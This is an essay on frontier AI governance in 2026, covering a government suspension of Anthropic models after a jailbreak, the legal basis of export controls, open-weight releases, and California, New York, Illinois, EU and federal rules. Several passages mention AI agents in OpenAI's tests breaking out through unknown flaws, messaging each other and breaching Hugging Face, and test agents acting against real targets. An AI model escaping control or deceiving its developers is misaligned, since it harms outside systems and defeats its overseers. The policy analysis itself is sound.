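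Anthropic objected mainly to the standard for recalling a model. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that every safeguard in the industry can be bypassed in some narrow way, so recalling models for this would essentially stop all new releases. This argument seems right. Anthropic did accept that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

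### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for organisations on an approved list, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable 5 remained unavailable, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide from 1 July, while Mythos 5 remained limited to selected American organisations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

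Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding work more often. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable "and future models", according to The Indian Express (2026). The order therefore gave officials some influence over models that Anthropic hadn't released yet, even though the White House had ruled out licensing ten days before the order.

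### What the suspension cost

Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. Legion, an American start-up that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June. It called the harm from losing access "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion had reason to exaggerate and could still use Claude Opus 4.8, but a small company can lose customers in under three weeks if its rivals have better tools.

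Other customers had to find out where they were using the models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to look for every internal tool, sales platform or agent that called either model, and to block or reroute it. A program that automatically adopts the newest model could have started depending on Fable 5 without anyone deciding that it should.

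Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers can have built much on it. Withdrawing a model after a year would break far more software, and a government would probably hesitate longer before doing it. An API release therefore becomes harder to reverse as customers depend on it more, even though cutting off access remains just as easy technically.

The order also took Mythos 5 away from the partners who were using it to defend networks. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, argues that the shutdown hurt defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. Defenders on the approved list lost access for two weeks, and partners outside the United States lost it for longer.

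### Was it legal?

Lutnick relied on two powers. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when a product might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. He used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public consultation.

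The order's weakness is that using a model over the internet may not be an export. Law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department said that remote use of cloud software is not an export. The House had also passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. The regulation behind the order is also aimed at military intelligence in a few countries, which makes it an odd basis for a rule that covered a Canadian programmer.

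The government's best reply is that customers can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Showing a program's source code to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export, but giving them the compiled program doesn't, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source from it.

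Rozenshtein, a law professor, finds the order's legal framework at least plausible on its face. He distinguishes between controls on the model's weights, on its dangerous answers, and on all access to it. Export law best fits controls on the weights. But the weights never leave the developer's servers when customers use an API, so controlling them would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, including some of the people needed to repair the safeguards.

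No court settled the question. Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, says in its notice *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that Legion dropped its suit after access returned. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the department has tools to limit the spread of their models.

### A switch that works, and its limits

The June case is good evidence that a developer can end access to an API model worldwide within hours, and can restore access with changed safeguards. A developer that keeps the weights can also start with strict safeguards and loosen them later. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company released Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter, then narrowed it over several weeks with advice from outside experts.

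The case is weak evidence that a government could force a resisting developer to withdraw a model, because Anthropic obeyed the same day even though it thought the order was a mistake. An American order would have much less force against a foreign company with no business in the United States. The order against Anthropic restricted only foreign nationals, so the company's American employees could lawfully have gone on using both models. It therefore did little about the dangers of internal deployment.

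It is also weak evidence on whether a withdrawal can stop an attack, because withdrawing a model protects people only from what that model can do and others can't. If Anthropic is right about the eight other models, a hostile intelligence service could have done the same work with one of them. One of the eight, Kimi K2.7, comes from Moonshot, a Chinese company whose K2.5 and K2.6 models are open-weight, according to Epoch AI's model list.

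*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the United States has no proportionate remedies when someone finds a problem in a model. Several remedies narrower than withdrawal are technically possible. A regulator could have ordered Anthropic to block all security work in Fable 5 until the new classifier was ready, which would have left lawyers and most other customers unaffected. An order could also set a deadline for the repair and suspend access only if the developer missed it.

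Officials would still need a way to tell a trivial jailbreak from a dangerous one. Anthropic proposes scoring each one by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure. A scale like this would be more useful if someone other than the developers did the scoring.

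### GPT-5.6 Sol and the slower release

On 26 June, OpenAI instead released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners, each approved by the government, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). OpenAI had shown officials the model beforehand and limited the release at their request. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming the long-term default because it keeps good tools from defenders and other users. CNA reported that Sam Altman said publicly he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

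General release came on 9 July, 13 days later. A White House official denied that the government had cleared it and said that no permission was required or granted, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic may have seen this differently, as a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved Fable 5 before its release, three days before Lutnick's order. Developers can rely very little on an informal approval.

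The preview was much less disruptive than the suspension. Few customers had built anything on Sol, and OpenAI could test its filters on legitimate work before millions of people encountered them. If someone had found a serious flaw, OpenAI would have had to notify about 20 organisations. Holding back a model for two weeks also avoids the choice between breaking customers' software and leaving a dangerous model running. However, nobody has reported what officials learned during the 13 days, so we can only guess at the benefit.

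The preview also controlled only what customers could do. Sol's part in the Hugging Face breach, which began the day after the public release, came through OpenAI's internal tests.

Both cases left a lot to officials' discretion. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) counts roughly 100 organisations with approved early access and finds no published criteria for choosing them. She wants a maximum review period after which a release goes ahead by default, a written reason for any restriction, and an appeal. Officials would give up little secrecy under these rules, since they could still classify the tests. A default of release assumes that the model is offered through an API, where the government can still act after release.

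### Open weights cannot come back

An order to withdraw an open-weight model can make the developer delete its download page, but it can't remove the copies on other people's machines. The European Commission, which can order a developer to restrict or recall a model, would have the same difficulty. The case for waiting before a release is therefore strongest for open-weight models.

Repairing an open-weight model after release doesn't help much either. If Fable 5 had been open-weight, Anthropic could have published its new classifier on 30 June, but the people most interested in the jailbreak would have had no reason to install it, and they wouldn't have needed the jailbreak anyway. AISI finds the safeguards of open models easy to bypass because nobody controls access, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

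The same permanence is useful to honest users. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself during the July breach. No government could have switched the model off partway through, nor could a developer's filter have blocked the defensive work as a suspected attack. A hospital that depends on a model has the same reason to want its own copy.

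The harm an open release adds depends on what people can already use. Epoch AI estimated in May that, since January 2026, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or eight points on its index of capabilities. Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model released five months earlier, scored 153.5.

Other measures give a somewhat longer gap. For hacking, AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on short tasks and Opus 4.5 from the previous November on its simulated networks, a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten in earlier internal tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking in October. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that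 the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's index, its four-month gap would be nearly eight months. Nobody has published a comparable figure for biological weapons, the danger that worries many people most.

Compute thresholds work badly for models with published weights. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the European threshold of 10^25. The model scored slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4, which came out six months earlier and took perhaps 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 86 times as much. The Grok figure is speculative, and the difference in scores is within the margin of error. Even so, the threshold misses a model whose weights can never be recalled and catches an older closed model of about the same ability, when the open model should be the higher priority. A regulator could reasonably set a lower threshold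 for developers that plan to publish their weights, and ask them for test results first.

### What four months can buy

Even if dangerous abilities spread, restricting them may give people time to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) argues that controls on models work less well as more developers become able to build a given capability, so society also has to reduce the harm that a given level of AI does. It can do this by making harmful use less likely, defending against it, and recovering faster. For a cyberattack on a hospital, that could mean arresting people who sell attack software, fixing the hospital's systems, and keeping backups of patients' records.

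Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls the time between a dangerous ability first appearing and becoming widely available an adaptation buffer. She thinks governments should use this time to strengthen defences rather than expect to stop the spread forever. On this view, to be worthwhile, the restrictions on Mythos 5 need only last long enough for defenders to find and fix the flaws that the model would find for an attacker.

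Small developers would need years to train a model with the same ability, but neither they nor criminals need to train one if a large company publishes one with open weights. The buffer then lasts only as long as open-weight models lag behind the frontier, which is a matter of months.

Whether a few months of restriction are enough depends on how fast defenders can repair vulnerable systems. Suppose they repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems every month, which may be possible for programs that update themselves. About 6% would still be vulnerable after four months, and under 1% after seven. If repairing half takes a year, as it might in hospitals with old equipment, 79% would still be vulnerable after four months and 67% after seven. In these slower cases, a few extra months of restriction achieve little unless someone also pays for new equipment. The Next Web quotes Henry Papadatos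 of the nonprofit SaferAI making a similar point, that a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week and a hospital can't.

The buffer also starts later than it seems to, because developers have to choose partners, and officials may have to approve them, before anyone can begin repairs. The June order cut partners off from Mythos 5 for at least 14 days, more than a tenth of a four-month buffer, although they could still use Anthropic's other models. A government that restricts a model to give defenders time should make sure those defenders keep access to it.

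Even fast defences have a gap that attackers can use. When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in its Firefox browser, the fix is public before users receive the update. In October Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks that need only one click from the victim. It did so for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. A browser company can probably adapt within four months by shipping fixes sooner after publishing them, but a maker of medical devices that needs approval for every change probably can't.

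The lag between closed and open models is only an average, and any developer at the frontier could end it by publishing its best model's weights. The White House's voluntary review covers certain closed models but reportedly leaves out open ones, which developers can't withdraw after release. To protect the lag, a government would have to review weights before developers publish them, and that would still leave out developers in other countries. Defenders should therefore plan for the shorter estimates of the lag and start with the systems that take longest to repair.

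## At which stage do current laws act?

When the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, it had to use export controls. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes this as one of several quick fixes by a government that relies on laws written for other industries. The European Union and three American states have laws written for frontier models, but the state laws give officials much less power than the export order did.

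Each of these laws has a trigger that determines which companies it covers, and duties for those companies. The duties can apply long after the trigger is met. A developer may fall under a law on the first day of a training run but not have to share any information about that model with anyone until its release.

| Measure | Trigger | First duty | Stage | Enforcement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
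| Executive Order 14110 (US) | A current or planned run above 10^26 FLOP | Report the run to the government | Compute | Reporting duty under a defence supply law | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| SB 1047 (California) | More than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million of computing | Secure the model, prepare a shutdown and write a safety plan before training | Compute | The attorney general could have sued | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
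| AI Act (EU) | Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or knowing the model will reach it | Compute or development | The Commission can evaluate, fine, restrict and recall | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| SB 53 (California) | Starting a run above 10^26 FLOP; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework | Development, deployment | Attorney general, up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
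| RAISE Act (New York) | Close to California's | Publish a safety framework | Development, deployment | Civil penalties | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Large frontier developers | Publish safety protocols | Development, deployment | Outside audits, reports to the state | Signed in July 2026 |
| Executive Order 14409 (US) | Score on a classified hacking test | None; the developer may offer access | Mostly deployment | None | In force since June 2026 |

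### Duties before training

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Developers had to tell the government about planned and ongoing training runs, how they protected the model weights, and what their safety tests had found. The government could not refuse a run. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, less than 15 months after it was signed, and no American rule has required notice of a training run since.

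California's SB 1047 would have gone further. Before training a model above the threshold, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety plan, but it would not have needed permission to start. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes the other main part of the bill as a duty to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Legislators added the $100 million condition after critics warned that cheaper computing would bring ordinary models above 10^26 FLOP.

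Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that rules for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether customers would use a model in a risky setting. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from the industry association CCIA, reports that he considered the bill too broad and not properly based on risk.

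The first objection applies to any compute threshold, but a crude filter can still be a useful first step. The second objection is weak against the duties that apply before training, because a thief who copies the weights can use them in settings the developer never intended.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which keeps the 10^26 FLOP threshold he had criticised but drops the duties that applied before training.

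### Notice in the European Union

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm across the Union, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that its model will pass this threshold, which may be before training starts. The developer from the earlier example, which plans to use 3 × 10^26 FLOP over 70 days, already knows this when it has settled its plan and reserved 100,000 chips. The Act's preamble makes the same point about compute that developers allocate in advance. If the two weeks started only when the run passed 10^25 FLOP, on the third day, the notice would be due on about the seventeenth day, when nearly a quarter of the run was over.

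The Commission can do little to stop a training run, because it can restrict, withdraw or recall only models on the market, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. However, the Commission's guidelines start a model's life cycle at pre-training, so the duties to assess risks and protect the weights can apply during the training of a model that later goes on sale. A model that a company never intends to sell, such as the one that led the breach of Hugging Face, may fall outside the Act entirely.

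The Act allows for models that the threshold misclassifies. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk, on grounds that include its test results and its number of business users. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California, New York and Illinois

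SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP or has "initiated the training" of one, according to the text in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer that intends to pass that threshold is therefore covered from the first day of the run. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

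A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The framework must cover the protection of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those internal risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it gives the office. By the day it releases a model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments.

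Developers do not have to announce a training run. A 70-day run can start and finish between two quarterly summaries, and the summaries cover a company's use of its models, which may not include training them.

The law's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. The breach of Hugging Face injured nobody, as far as is known, so probably only one clause could have required OpenAI to report it, the one on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. That clause also requires the deception to show a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could disagree about whether agents that got out through unknown flaws were deceiving anyone.

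Singer and colleagues think California will need to make sure companies report enough about serious incidents, and the clause on theft is the obvious place to start. By the time a stolen model has injured someone, the state has lost its best chance to limit the damage. Oddly, SB 53's whistleblower protections define these incidents more broadly, to include thefts that cause only a loss of property.

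Only the attorney general can enforce the law's main duties, and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's revenue. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the European maximum would be $600 million. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicts that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions.

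A developer also breaks the law if it departs from its own framework, but it decides what the framework promises. If it weakens a promise, it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development almost two months after SB 53 took effect, and the law doesn't forbid such a change. In July 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that no law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate.

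In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, defends the states' approach. He considers compulsory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Brookings, another think tank, describes California as choosing to require disclosure rather than limit what models can do.

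This is a sensible first step if somebody uses the information. From January 2027, California must publish an annual summary of incidents, and its technology department must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. One criterion for that recommendation is whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and a trigger based on test scores would do badly on it.

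New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul made an amendment a condition of her approval, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and signed the bill on 19 December 2025. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, finds that the changes brought the act closer to California's law and removed the ban on dangerous releases.

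New York's amended RAISE Act requires large developers to publish an annual framework that covers internal use, and every frontier developer to publish a report before it deploys a model, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

Illinois's SB 315, which became law on 6 July 2026, contains the first American requirement for outside audits of frontier developers, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. KPMG (2026) describes it as otherwise building on the New York and California laws. Before the bill became law, Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight* reported a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

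The audits required in Illinois can check claims that California only requires companies to publish. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate, so the Illinois audits may also improve oversight in states that don't require them. A federal law could override all three state laws.

### The National Security Agency's test

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is unusual in selecting models by what they can do (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of hacking ability and decide how well a model must do to become a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, makes that decision after consulting other officials.

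A developer that takes part can ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets the standard. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer also works with the government to choose those partners, so that companies running critical infrastructure can use the model to improve their defences. The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait longer.

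The order also tells the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs. Defenders need this kind of help to benefit from a delayed release. But the Treasury had not specifically asked for money for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Participation is voluntary, and the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval for developing, publishing or releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service identifies several possible gaps: developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short. It also warns that attackers may target the federal systems that hold sensitive details about the models.

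The trigger also covers only hacking ability, so a model that could help somebody make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. Because the NSA needs a model to test, officials can learn about a training run through the order only if the developer approaches them during it.

Critics object most to the secrecy. According to De Mooy, the White House announced in August that it would not publish the framework. There is a good case for keeping the test itself secret, because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen. This avoids the problem OpenAI had with ExploitBench. A published test might also show foreign hackers which attacks American officials consider difficult.

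De Mooy accepts that the assessment methods should stay classified but wants the trigger for a review to be public. She points out that export rules have long worked this way. The government published the encryption key lengths and processor speeds at which its controls applied, and kept its assessment methods secret. With a public trigger, a developer could predict before a training run ended whether the model would face a review. Under her proposal, each review would end in one of five decisions, ranging from approval to a restriction under a named legal power, and the government would publish yearly figures on the number of reviews and their results.

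Publishing this much would reveal little about the test, and it would let developers plan and let outsiders judge whether the reviews work. People who disagree about regulation share the complaint. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* says the administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria. In a column that appears in Instapundit's *America's AI Regulation Should Be Rooted in Free Enterprise Principles*, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute thinks an unexplained delay is risky for a rich company and impossible for a start-up that publishes its weights.

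Secrecy also makes it hard to tell how voluntary the process is. De Mooy finds no legal power to make companies hand over their models, but suspects that they comply because resisting would be worse for them. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, whom Ramzanali and Lenhart cite, call this way of governing "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary rules.

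### The White House accord

The accord that Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX focuses more on what happens inside the companies, mainly through internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force set the first deadlines, but the accord remains nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

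According to CNA, each company is supposed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of its models. It also has to announce how it will introduce controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for these controls, and they will "aim" to have independent board committees meet to review compliance. The auditors could therefore start work a month before the standards are in place.

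The Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco reports in *EUA* that the controls will cover critical areas, including cybersecurity and biosecurity, and that the companies will coordinate through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. The term "critical areas" still lacks a full definition, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026).

Such controls would apply while a company trains and tests its models, which is when the accidents of 2026 happened. In that respect the companies have promised more than any of the state laws requires. But nobody can fine a company for missing a deadline, and the companies will write the minimum standards themselves.

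### Can any of these laws stop a training run?

The EU and California use compute to decide which developers to regulate, and California then narrows its list by revenue. The duties are only partly tied to finished models. Under California's SB 53, only the report at release concerns a particular model. The framework, the summaries of internal risk and the whistleblower protections apply to the company year-round, including during training. A developer can meet nearly all of its duties by writing documents.

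The whistleblower rules may be the most useful of these during a run. A large developer must give its safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and its directors must see the reports at least once a quarter. Such a channel might have carried the warning that got lost inside OpenAI before the July breach. But a quarterly report could have come too late, because staff first noticed the agents' messages about six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

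No measure now in force lets an official forbid a training run before it starts, and New York's act won't change that when it takes effect in January. Export controls come closest, because the government can use them to keep chips from a foreign company, but they don't stop an American developer from training at home. The European Commission can act against a model on the market, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty. If a developer promised in its own framework to halt training under certain conditions, California could fine it for breaking the promise, but the developer could change the framework first.

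Several proposals would give officials more power when a model is released. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to give the Energy Department detailed information about a frontier model before deploying it. According to *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, the department could then nationalise the technology if it thought certain disasters were likely enough.

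A draft federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require transparency, outside audits and security tests for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is forming around published safety frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as further examples. Of the bills already discussed, the FRONTIER Act and Sanders and Casar's bill come closest to giving the government control over a training run, the first through emergency suspension and the second through approvals.

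### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger on the company instead of the model. In their illustration, a law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The rules would apply to the company's overall procedures, such as how it vets staff, protects its methods and monitors its internal systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this entity-based regulation and compare it with banking, where regulators supervise the bank because its failure can make a safe financial product risky overnight. By contrast, regulators can approve drugs as products because what a manufacturer does later rarely makes a drug that has left the factory more dangerous.

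One of their arguments is that compute is becoming hard to count. When a run fails and restarts from a checkpoint, it isn't obvious whether the repeated work should count. A developer might also use a model above the threshold to discover a better design, then train a smaller successor below the threshold, and a law would have to say whether it also covers the successor. If states answered such questions differently, a model could fall under the law in one state but not in another.

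They also point to OpenAI's o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding in 2024 but almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. They don't want a dangerous ability to be the trigger either, because a developer would then have a reason not to look for it. The same objection applies to Executive Order 14409, because the developer decides whether to submit its model, even though the NSA does the testing.

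The July breach supports their view that much of the danger lies outside any single model, since it depended on many agents working together and on how OpenAI ran its tests. Rules for the company could have covered both, whether or not OpenAI meant to release the model. They could also apply before a training run begins, because a company knows its budget in advance. A duty to secure its data centres would then apply from the first checkpoint, and no official would need to predict what the model could do.

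The most serious objection to such a law is that it misses a small company with a dangerous model. If the cost of a given ability keeps falling about 4.2-fold a year, as the figures for chips and algorithms suggested, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $100 million in 1.6 years, and the company doing it then would be far below the trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan want to spare small firms and care most about the frontier, where new dangers are likely to appear first. That is reasonable for detecting a new danger but not for containing one that has spread. A power to designate individual models, like the European Commission's, would help close this gap.

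A spending trigger also depends on definitions that companies can dispute. Under the sample wording, research counts if the company foreseeably aims at reasoning comparable to or better than typical human thought, and a large software firm could dispute for years whether its research meets that definition. The trigger also would not have covered AISI, even though its own test of Mythos 5 led agents to act against real targets.

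Howell (2026) raises a different objection in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, arguing that frontier developers can't manage the risks alone and that the industries using AI matter just as much. Her point holds for a bank that relies on a bad model for its lending, but a bank can't do anything about weights stolen before the model had any customers.

In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* (April 2026), Ball opposed a licensing agency like the one for drugs, partly because he doubted that one body could understand the whole range of risks. He wanted private organisations to verify companies' safety claims instead. Ball now works at OpenAI, which a licensing law would cover.

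The executive branch is considering a related idea, a self-regulatory organisation like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. In a version described in Lawfare, the organisation's rules would legally bind every frontier developer, and a developer could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Unlike the White House accord, this would give the industry's promises legal force. Critics expect such a body to fall under the industry's control or to stifle the industry. Lawfare recommends designing its governance carefully and giving the supervising agency real control, but the proposals so far include little detail on how to do either.
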